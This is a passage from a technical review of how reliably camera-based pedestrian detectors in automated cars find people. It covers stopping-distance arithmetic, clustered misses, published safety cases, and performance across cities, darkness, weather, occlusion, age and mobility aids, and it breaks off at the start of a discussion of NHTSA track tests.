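Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the camera image and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, or about 23 metres in total.

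Suppose a pedestrian standing in the car's path first becomes visible at 40 metres. The car can travel for another 1.2 seconds, covering 17 metres, before it must react. At 30 frames per second, the detector has about 37 frames in which to find the person. The table shows how the number of frames changes with the situation.

| Situation | Stopping distance | Time left for detection | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
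| 30 km/h, pedestrian visible at 40 m | 10 m | 3.6 s | 108 |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian visible at 40 m | 23 m | 1.2 s | 37 |
| 50 km/h, braking at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, visible at 40 m | 31 m | 0.6 s | 19 |
| 60 km/h, pedestrian visible at 40 m | 31 m | 0.5 s | 15 |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian steps out at 25 m | 23 m | 0.1 s | 4 |

If the person stepped out at 20 metres, even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision at 50 km/h. The car would have to drive more slowly wherever someone could appear that close.

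The result also depends on the assumed stopping distance. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues use 29 metres for 50 km/h, which would leave only 24 frames in the main example. They suggest measuring detectors separately on people 10 to 20 metres away and 30 to 50 metres away, since these ranges matter most at 30 and 50 km/h respectively.

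The delay includes computing time, but tests can leave it out. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that testers may timestamp a detector's output with the time the sensor recorded the data. A detector that takes an extra 0.2 seconds then gets the same score as a faster one, even though the car travels another 2.8 metres in that time.

### Misses per frame and misses per encounter

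Detectors usually miss an object in some frames and find it in others, so the car's tracking software keeps tracking an object through short runs of misses. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Ten misses in a row would be enough for a similar tracker to lose a pedestrian.

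Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. If its errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses a person in all of ten given frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If its errors are fully correlated, it finds the person either in every frame or in none, so the probability is 5%. Either detector would meet a requirement of "at most 5% misses per frame".

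Real detectors probably lie in between. For example, 1% of pedestrians might be hard to detect, perhaps because of their clothing, so that the detector misses each of them in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 4.1%. Its average miss rate would still be 5%. But it would miss about 1 pedestrian in 290 for ten frames in a row, and nearly all of them would be from the hard-to-detect 1%.

Assuming that detection errors are independent across frames can make a simple remedy look better than it is. Si and colleagues consider a rule that accepts a pedestrian if the detector finds the person in at least two of three frames. They treat the detector's average precision of 90.2% as its chance of success in each frame and calculate that the rule raises this to 97.3%, on the stated assumption that the frames are independent. But at 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h moves less than a metre between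 the first frame and the third, so the three images may be almost the same. If the errors were fully correlated, the figure would stay at 90.2%.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Above that, the rate made little difference, while the length of the gaps in detection still had a much larger effect.

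### What is known about the correlation

Some misses last only one frame. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often lose an object between successive frames even when little has moved. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that are missed in one frame but detected in the frames before and after. A tracker can usually keep track of the object through such a miss.

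Other misses continue from frame to frame because their cause remains. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and gives the example of a distant black car that absorbs the lidar's light. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a template for perception safety cases, therefore relates errors in individual frames to dangerous sequences separately for each condition. Errors caused by falling rain may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by an object's surface can recur in every frame.

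The published results for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, allow a rough check of whether misses are independent of one another. In the independent tests, its detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If each miss had been unrelated to the others, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high, so misses clustered even in a simulator with clear weather and one pedestrian at a time.

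Much longer gaps occur in recordings of real traffic. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well three systems detect cars and trucks. One system missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for about 16 seconds, and in another recording a system missed one for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. Their scoring rule also counts a vehicle as missed if the system places its centre more than two metres from the true position, so the system may have detected something there.

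Because the correlation depends on the cause, engineers cannot apply a figure from another detector to their own. They need to measure misses per encounter, for example as the share of pedestrians the car fails to detect in time to stop.

### A safety case for pedestrian crossings

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked from a rule for the whole car to requirements for its detector. The rule was that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The ODD was British roads in daylight, and the safety case assumed that people crossed only at crossings. For the detector, this led to three requirements:

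- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on it or within one metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames.
- It must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues' estimate that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop does not follow from their assumed braking rate. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not mention such an allowance in the calculation.

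The reason for the one-in-five rule was that the car's limited computing power might not let the detector find everyone in every frame, and the next software component ignored changes that lasted only one frame.

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a detector trained on JAAD, a public set of street videos, against the requirements. The data fell short in many ways. They came from North America and Eastern Europe, included nobody with an umbrella or a visible disability, and mostly included pedestrians much closer than 50 metres. The detector also missed many of the smallest figures, as these log-average miss rates show.

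| Height in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8% | 16% | 26% |

The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds, which produce between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. This average is useful for comparing detectors, but a car runs at only one threshold. At 30 frames per second, even 0.01 false alarms per image means 18 a minute, so a car would probably need a stricter threshold and would then miss more people than the table suggests.

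The team had no software to test the one-in-five rule, so the safety case had no evidence for the requirement most directly tied to the danger. It was still useful because it showed exactly which data and tests were missing. Borg and colleagues later adapted its requirements for SMIRK and tested the rule.

### Whether a test result supports the claim

Even a good test score supports a safety claim only under certain assumptions. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set these out in 2019. They began with a "safety contract", the same kind of requirement as Burton's formula described earlier. Their next step was to write the inference from test to road as a formula:

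E(s) > measurement target ⇒ probability of G(i, M(i)) > required performance

E(s) is the result of a test on a sample s, such as the share of images that the detector got right. As before, G is the guarantee that the output M(i) must satisfy. The arrow is the difficult part. To justify it, a developer has to support four claims:

- The sample can reveal the faults that matter.
- The sample is representative of the conditions of use.
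- The measured quantity tracks actual safety performance.
- The result extends to the whole input domain, including causes of failure that nobody has identified.

Burton and colleagues examined the first two claims for partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a network on CityPersons, found internal features that responded mainly to the lower body, and masked the lower half of the detected pedestrians in 383 images from Munich. One of these features was active for 85% of the unmasked pedestrians but only 5% of the masked ones. They concluded that only counting how many hidden pedestrians the network misses would not reveal why it misses them. A developer could respond by hiding different parts of the body in the test images.

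The experiment is weaker evidence that the detector fails. The team had chosen features that responded to the lower body, so masking the lower body was expected to cause a drop. In their published example, the detector still found the woman whose legs they had masked.

In a later extension, researchers used subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain probabilities, to express how far a test result supports the contract. Developers can then report doubts about a test set along with the score, but the method does not determine what score is safe enough.

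### What SMIRK's tests added

Borg and colleagues turned the crossing requirements into testable limits. The table compares some of these limits with the results of the independent tests, before and after they added the anomaly detector.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
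| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates the detector's success, because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian.)

Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete system met every requirement. With the anomaly detector, 97.7% of sequences passed the five-frame rule. This meets the 3% limit on failures in their results, but not the written requirement that 99% of sequences should pass.

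Moving the rule from one project to the other also changed how much time it covers. Five frames last a sixth of a second at the crossing system's 30 frames per second, but half a second at SMIRK's ten. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels almost ten metres in half a second.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those it was trained on well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. At first the team gave it whole frames, but the background hid the differences that mattered. The detector worked better when given only the contents of the detected box, but it was still unreliable within ten metres of the car, so the team switched it off at that range.

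The anomaly detector's mistakes mostly affected a male road worker, one of three people in the independent test images. The others were a woman in business dress and a child. Adding the detector raised the miss rate for the road worker from 0.08% to 3.8%, and he accounted for 92% of the additional misses. His work clothes may be the reason, since none of the three training figures wore any. The pedestrian detector had still found him, but the anomaly detector, which is a safety mechanism, then discarded the detection. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it continues to reject it, so a single wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter.

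The two collisions in SMIRK's braking tests fit the stopping-distance formula. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and the pedestrian started 20 metres away. With the delay and braking assumed at the start of this section, the car would need 29 metres to stop. In the other, it was travelling at 11 metres per second with 15 metres available, and would need almost 16.

Borg and colleagues found that the simulator provided too few examples of things that are not pedestrians, because scenes contained only what someone had added. The network learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team included images of cylinders. They also learned that choosing between trained versions of the network involved a safety decision, because the scoring formula determined which errors counted most. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures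 might have changed the results of the braking tests.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

None of these projects derived its accuracy limits from an acceptable level of risk. Burton and colleagues used letters as placeholders for the numbers in their example requirements, and SMIRK's 93% came from an example in a guidance document. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, similarly criticizes the 2019 and 2020 work and offers a method for calculating the limits.

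Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The pilot is the main safeguard, so the system has a fairly lenient target: it may fail to report a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

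P(failure) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses. The failure probability equals the target when the miss rate is about 12.4%. Pai requires a slightly lower miss rate of 10%, which gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000.

He also calculates how many test images are needed to keep the measured miss rate close to the true one:

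number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted difference and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ = 0.001, testers need 26,393 independent images. Fifteen minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains about that many frames, but consecutive frames are not independent.

The same formula could produce a requirement for pedestrian recognition, but its assumption of independent errors would matter more. An automated driving system has no pilot or driver to notice its mistakes, so it needs a much stricter target. Tightening the target by a factor of 2,000, to one failure in 10 million encounters, would lower the permitted miss rate only from 12.4% to just under 4%. The change is this small because the formula treats each new image as an independent chance to detect the pedestrian. If the errors were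 fully correlated, a detector with a 10% miss rate would fail in 10% of encounters, 500 times as often as Pai's original target allows.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that engineers may assume independence when setting requirements, but not when verifying them. They must test the system on realistic, correlated image sequences, and the overall target of 2 failures in 10,000 encounters remains a separate requirement. The per-image figure is therefore a useful design goal, but most of the proof has to come from testing whole encounters. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure.

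### Which misses endanger someone

All these rates count every miss equally, although most misses do not lead to a collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides measures of danger into those based on the time until a collision, those based on distances such as the braking distance, and those based on reachability, meaning the places each road user could get to.

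Kaul and colleagues measure a miss by the hardest braking it would require. For a stationary object at distance R, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop for an object detected 40 metres away. If it does not detect the object until 20 metres away, it needs 6.1 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. Below about 14 metres, it needs more than 10 m/s², the assumed limit of a car's braking.

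By this measure, 70% to 84% of the missed cars and trucks in nuScenes required only mild braking, if any. But the method flagged many harmless misses because its collision check ignored lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the automated vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check flagged only 2% of all missed vehicles but could overlook a collision caused by a later change of direction. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their measures for finding cases to investigate, not for certifying safety.

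Storms, Mori and Peters (2023), in *SURE-Val*, were more cautious. They treated an object as irrelevant only if it could not cause a collision even under worst-case assumptions about reaction, braking and the other road user's movements. In city recordings from nuScenes, this rule removed only 10% of the objects near the car. To check it, they deleted those objects from the input of a network that predicts how people drive, and found no sign that its predictions changed. The predictions changed when they instead deleted all vehicles within two metres of the car's line of travel.

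The two results differ so much because Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard the car would have had to brake for the vehicles it missed, while Storms and colleagues asked which objects could become dangerous. Developers can use the first approach to rank past failures, but they need something closer to the second if they want to leave objects out of a safety requirement.

Some researchers also weight misses by the harm that a collision would cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time to collision with its likely severity. In an example from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector finds five of nine objects and misses a cyclist in a dangerous position. It raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100%, but its safety score is zero because hitting the cyclist would probably be fatal. The zero reflects the dangerous miss, but the score would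 be the same if the detector missed ten such cyclists.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to detect, as the crossing results showed, and they often become visible late, so the detector has fewer frames to find them. Testers who exclude heavily hidden people from the score because the task seems unfair also remove some of the encounters with the least time to stop.

Filtering by the car's path is also riskier for pedestrians than for vehicles. Suppose someone is standing on the pavement, three metres from the car's path and 21 metres ahead, while the car approaches at 50 km/h. If that person runs across at two metres per second, they reach the path after 1.5 seconds, just as the car does. The car needs 23 metres to stop, so it would have had to slow down before the person moved. A test that counts only pedestrians already in the car's path would not record a failure to recognise this person until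 it was too late to stop.

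## How pedestrian detectors perform in new places, weather and light

A developer who has set a limit on missed pedestrians still has to check whether the detector stays within it in another city or after dark. Researchers usually do this by training a detector on images from one set of conditions and testing it on images from another. They call the difference between the two sets a domain shift.

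Many of them report the log-average miss rate, the same average over nine confidence thresholds that the crossing study in the previous section used. For example, if the miss rate falls from 20% at 0.01 false alarms per image to 5% at 1 false alarm per image, by the same factor from each threshold to the next, the log-average is 10%. The headline figure usually covers only the "reasonable" subset, which is people at least 50 pixels tall in the image and at least 65% visible.

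### A different city and a different data set

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer between public data sets. Caltech is video from Los Angeles, while CityPersons comes from 27 cities in and around Germany. Of the four detectors in the table, CSP and BGCNet are specialised for pedestrians, and the other two are general object detectors. All figures are log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset.

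| Detector | Caltech, trained there | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

BGCNet was the best of the four on familiar data, but Cascade R-CNN did better on unfamiliar data. Hasan and colleagues blamed designs tuned to particular benchmarks. They compared an older Faster R-CNN with and without adjustments for pedestrians. The adjustments improved its score on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% (lower is better), but when both versions were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the adjusted one did worse (21.1% against 17.6%).

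Training data also mattered, but it did not always have to come from the dataset used for testing. On EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN scored 6.9% when trained on that dataset and 17.4% when trained on CityPersons. On CityPersons, the version trained on EuroCity Persons, which has about ten times as many people, scored 10.9%, slightly better than the version trained on CityPersons itself. The best Caltech result in the study, 2.5%, came from a detector trained on a large mixture of surveillance and street images and then on EuroCity Persons, without any Caltech images.

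The data sets in these experiments differ in their cameras and labelling rules as well as their cities. Caltech and CityPersons use boxes of a fixed shape, for example, while EuroCity Persons does not. Suppose a detector has learned to draw boxes 41 pixels wide and 100 high, and the new data set has a box 20 pixels wide around a slim person seen from the side. The intersection over union is at most 2,000/4,100, or 0.49, so the test records a miss although the detector found the person. Such labelling differences may cause some of the drop between data sets.

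Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) tested the Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, as the part that extracts features from the image in a follow-up paper, *Pedestrian Detection*. The network performed very well on familiar data but worse than older convolutional networks when the domain shift was large. That finding covers one design from several years ago, and developers can now start from much larger pretrained models.

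*Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) fine-tuned a text-prompted detector on street images from either Shanghai or Wuhan and tested it in the other city. The paper describes the results as reasonable in both directions, but the objects were roadside fixtures such as traffic lights and fire hydrants. Unlike pedestrians, these stand still and look much alike within a city, so the results are encouraging but only indirect evidence of how well such detectors would find pedestrians in a new place.

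Some models, such as SAM3, can find people from a short text prompt without additional training. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites a comparison in which SAM3's predecessor, SAM, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 59.8%, against 72% for a conventional YOLO detector. This suggests that skipping task-specific training worsens detection, but the comparison used images of apples, so it doesn't indicate how much worse detection would be on a street.

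### Night, rain and fog

The effect of darkness is easier to isolate because the day and night images in EuroCity Persons follow the same labelling rules. For that reason, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used the dataset in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They tested two detectors trained on daytime images: a Cascade R-CNN from the Pedestron software collection and YOLO26x, a recent general detector. They then fine-tuned both on 4,000 real night images and repeated the night test. The table gives the detectors' log-average miss rates.

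| Pedestrians | Detector | Day | Night, before night training | Night, after night training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable subset | Pedestron | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| | YOLO26x | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Small in the image | Pedestron | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| | YOLO26x | 11% | 17% | 13% |
| Partly hidden | Pedestron | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| | YOLO26x | 22% | 36% | 28% |
| All | Pedestron | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| | YOLO26x | 15% | 19% | 16% |

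At night, the overall score rises by four to six points, and it more than doubles for the reasonable subset, the people a detector ought to find most easily. Training on night images brought Pedestron's overall score back to its daytime level, so much of the loss came from a lack of night examples. It did not do the same for the reasonable subset, where both detectors stayed at 7%. The day and night images show different people in different traffic, so darkness may not explain all of the remaining loss.

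George and colleagues also converted 4,266 daytime images into artificial night scenes and used those for training instead. Their conversion method improved Pedestron's overall score from 20% to 16%. Two existing methods made the score worse, in one case to 37%, partly because they distorted pedestrians or made them too dark to recognise but kept the old labels.

Darkness affects some pedestrian detectors much more than others. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight ready-made detectors on 8,311 images from four data sets. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, compares plain miss rates by day and night. For adults, Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 4.5% by day to 7.3% at night, while CSP's rose from 28.6% to 63.4%. The average over all eight detectors (18.8% by day and 37.7% at night) describes neither detector well.

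Part of the difference between detectors may come from their settings. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), the pedestrian detector ALFNet missed 7% of people with a confidence threshold of zero and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. A plain miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of false alarms. Researchers designed the log-average miss rate to avoid this problem.

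Studies of bad weather mostly use average precision, which summarises how precision changes as recall increases; a perfect score is 100%. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) trained a detector on clear daytime scenes and tested it on clear and rainy nights. Its average score across all object classes was 40.2% on clear nights and 20.2% on rainy ones, and its score for cars fell from 65.2% to 41.9%. For people on foot, it scored 43.9% on clear nights. On rainy nights it scored 9.1% for riders and 2.2% for motorbikes, a near-total failure on some vulnerable road users that the class average conceals.

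*CD-FKD* (2026) also used clear daytime images for training and added fog by day and rain at dusk to the test conditions. Its method, in which one network learns to reproduce another's internal features, scored 38.3% on average over four unfamiliar conditions, compared with 27.2% for a standard Faster R-CNN. Better training helps, but a developer can't tell from an average over fog, rain and clear nights which of them to exclude from the operational design domain.

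There is even less evidence for snow. Li and colleagues wanted to compare weather conditions but found too few images with snow or fog for a statistical test. They had 277 rainy images and 3,800 without rain. For another 1,856 images, neither the two annotators nor an arbitrator could determine the weather.

### Hidden and distant people

Being partly hidden affects pedestrian detection more than darkness does. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) compares published results on CityPersons by how much of the person is visible. CSP's log-average miss rate was 7.3% for people at least 90% visible, 10.4% for those 65% to 90% visible, and 49.3% for those less than 65% visible. APD, which had the best score on the "reasonable" subset, did only slightly better on the heavily hidden group, at 46.6%.

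The result also depends on how "heavily hidden" is defined. Hasan and colleagues list 39.4% for CSP on the same data set, but their group leaves out people who are less than 20% visible, which probably explains most of the ten-point difference. The lower figure therefore excludes cases such as a child with only their head showing above a car bonnet.

Which part of the body is hidden also seems to matter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that, with the threshold at 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden, but only about 4 points higher when the nose was. This fits the earlier experiment in which a network had features that responded mainly to the lower body. But the two cases aren't equivalent, because a person with hidden ankles is often standing behind something that also hides the legs, while a person with a hidden nose may just be facing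 away.

People in crowds block one another from view. RC-DETR, a detector developed for crowds, had a log-average miss rate of 38.9% on the CrowdHuman data set. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* describes this as among the best results on that benchmark.

Training on a different data set harms detection of distant pedestrians, who appear small in the image, much more than detection overall. In Hasan and colleagues' tests on EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN's score for people 50 to 75 pixels tall worsened from 12.6% when it was trained on that data set to 40.5% when it was trained on CityPersons. For the whole reasonable subset, the score worsened only from 6.9% to 17.4%. A fast car needs to detect people while they are still far away, so a developer moving to a new city would want the result for small figures before the overall one.

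### What other sensors could add

Nearly all of these results come from ordinary colour cameras. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in darkness, but fog and heavy rain scatter lidar's laser light. Weather affects radar much less, but radar's resolution is so coarse that a pedestrian can merge with the parked car beside them. A thermal camera records heat radiation, so a person usually stands out at night, but less so on a summer day when the street is about as warm as skin.

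A different sensor, such as an infrared camera, does not remove the problem of unfamiliar data. *Descriptor* (2026) introduces LYNRED-MDS, a set of infrared and colour driving images. It also reports how a detector trained on each of several data sets performed on the others. Models trained on LLVIP did poorly on other sets, even though LLVIP is far larger than most of them. The model trained on LYNRED-MDS infrared images came second on three of five unfamiliar sets. *Descriptor* calls these results preliminary because they cover only one detector design.

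Thermal cameras can also help when the finished car doesn't have one. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* pairs a thermal camera with a colour camera to label road users in dark scenes automatically. This could supply the night examples that George and colleagues found so useful.

Separate tests of each sensor are not enough to calculate how often a commercial car with several sensors misses pedestrians. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians at night, the lidar misses 5%, and the car responds if either detects someone. The car could miss anywhere from 0%, if the lidar detects everyone the camera misses, to 5%, if the camera also misses everyone the lidar misses. To measure the actual rate, testers need recordings of the same encounters from both sensors, preferably in rain and fog, where the sensors perform worst. The public experiments also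 score single images, whereas a car combines many frames and runs software that its manufacturer may never publish.

### Children and adults

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors did clearly worse on children. Li and colleagues confirmed this with newer detectors and more data. Their annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing blocking them from view. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and data set. Faster R-CNN had one of the lowest miss rates overall, but it missed children five times as often as adults (26.1% against 5.2%).

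At night, the average miss rate for children rose to 63.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a night sample of only 71 children, so a single detector's miss rate of 62% could be off by about 11 points either way.

Size probably explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes of children and of undetected people were both concentrated at the small end of the size range. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would show how much of the gap has other causes, such as different body proportions or a shortage of children in the training data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled over 90,000 people in widely used data sets and found that children were extremely underrepresented.

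The danger to a child in the road is the same whether or not size is the cause. A child 1.1 metres tall appears as tall in an image at 30 metres as a 1.7-metre adult does at 46 metres. If that is the minimum height in pixels that a detector needs, a car travelling at 50 km/h detects the child 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds, later than the adult. The car in the previous section's main stopping-distance example had only 1.2 seconds in total.

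### Skin tone and sex

The two versions of Li and colleagues' study report different results for skin tone. The first reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and took its title from that result. In the revised version, the average miss rates were 29.7% for dark-skinned people and 30.2% for light-skinned people, and the difference was not significant. Both versions list the same 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, so the change did not come from a larger sample.

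The later average also combines detectors with different results. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. None of the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference. All the skin-tone labels come from one data set, BDD100k, so the results are weak evidence for any general claim, including that there is no gap.

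By day, the eight detectors missed men and women at nearly the same rate (17.2% and 17.3%), but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. The gap at night was significant for six of the detectors, and a test on daytime images alone would not have revealed it.

### People with mobility aids

Good results for wheelchair users come from detectors trained on many examples of them. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a Montréal car park and labelled over 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on the images. YOLOX, one of the best, had an average precision of 88.9% for people moving their own wheelchairs and 66.2% for pedestrians without aids, but only 16.2% for people with canes.

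The figure for canes is low because the detector often labelled people with canes as ordinary pedestrians, rather than missing them, since a cane is thin and hard to see. A car would still brake for them, but it might expect them to cross faster than they can.

The setting was also much easier than a street. The volunteers were graduate students who do not use mobility aids themselves, and they shared three wheelchairs, two walking frames and two canes. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, and all filming took place on one day. Training and test images therefore showed the same site and equipment.

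*Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* used 2,000 varied internet pictures, in which 942 people with a visible disability were labelled. Results for this group were again good. YOLOX's average precision, here under a stricter scoring rule, was 68% for people with a disability, 56% for children and 52% for elderly people. Wheelchairs and walking frames have regular, distinctive shapes, which may help. "Elderly" meant anyone who looked 50 or older to the researcher who labelled the pictures, so some of the errors in that class come from the vague definition. The test set had only 196 images.

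Both studies suggest that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users. Neither measured how often a detector trained on ordinary street images misses them, which a developer using such a detector needs to know. Other image collections are of limited help. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, but all show indoor settings such as hospitals.

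### From a test result to a safety argument

*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a University of Oldenburg dissertation on camera-based detection, examines how results like these can become evidence. It opens with a street scene from CityPersons. After Feifel added random black and white pixels to the image, a state-of-the-art detector no longer found the pedestrian directly in front of the car. The software processed the image without malfunctioning, so the case falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

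In the terms of ISO 21448, the noise is a triggering condition that exposes a "functional insufficiency", a weakness already in the network. Feifel argues that developers must reduce such weaknesses and then show with measurements that they succeeded. George and colleagues' night experiment can illustrate these steps. Darkness, the triggering condition, raised Pedestron's log-average miss rate from 14% to 20%, which revealed a weakness. Training on night images brought the rate back to 14%, which is evidence that the countermeasure worked. A reviewer could object that performance on the reasonable subset did not fully recover, and that a log-average miss rate does not measure the rate of misses per encounter.

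Feifel's own proposals address two gaps in this kind of evidence. The first is that ordinary scores count every missed pedestrian equally, so he uses metrics that prioritise people who matter for the car's next action. The second is that a score does not show why an error occurred. Feifel points out that poor generalisation and poor robustness to disturbances are closely related and hard to separate, which makes it difficult to choose a countermeasure from the score alone.

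He therefore built a detector whose internal features correspond to body parts. During training, the network learns to give similar internal values to image regions that show the same part, such as a head, and clearly different values to regions that show different parts. Engineers can then compare a detection with the stored pattern for each part to see which parts the detector relied on. If it misses people behind parked cars, engineers could check whether it depends too much on legs. He also trained the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

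This makes errors easier to explain, but engineers first have to produce the errors by choosing conditions to test. Abrecht and colleagues note that random samples are not always suitable for measuring the influence of a specific factor. Researchers therefore pick darkness, rain or hidden legs on purpose, and their results show how sensitive a detector is to those conditions but not to conditions nobody picked. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a sensor that changes with age. A detector might pass every night test with a new camera but do worse after the lens has spent several winters on the road. None of the experiments described here varied the age of the camera.

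## What track tests and road mileage show about missed pedestrians

The results in the previous section come mostly from single images scored on a computer. Track tests cover the whole car, including its sensors, tracking software and brakes, using a dummy as the pedestrian. Most published track tests are of driver assistance in production cars, not automated driving systems, but outsiders can buy these cars and repeat the tests.

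### Eleven cars and one dummy

In 2020, testers supervised by the US regulator NHTSA drove eleven cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy with swinging arms. Hsu reports the results for four scenarios, in which the dummy walked across from the near side at 5 km/h, ran across from the far side at 8 km/h, stood on the near side of the road facing away, or walked ahead of the car at 5 km/h. The testers ran these scenarios in daylight and in darkness without street lamps, using low and high beams. They recorded whether the collision warning came on, but not whether the car stopped.

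The published counts add up to 533 runs. The cars gave no warning in 8% of runs by day, 33% on low beams and 17% on high beams. Conditions were favourable, with clear weather and nothing hiding the dummy. The table shows the number of runs with a warning for five of the cars.

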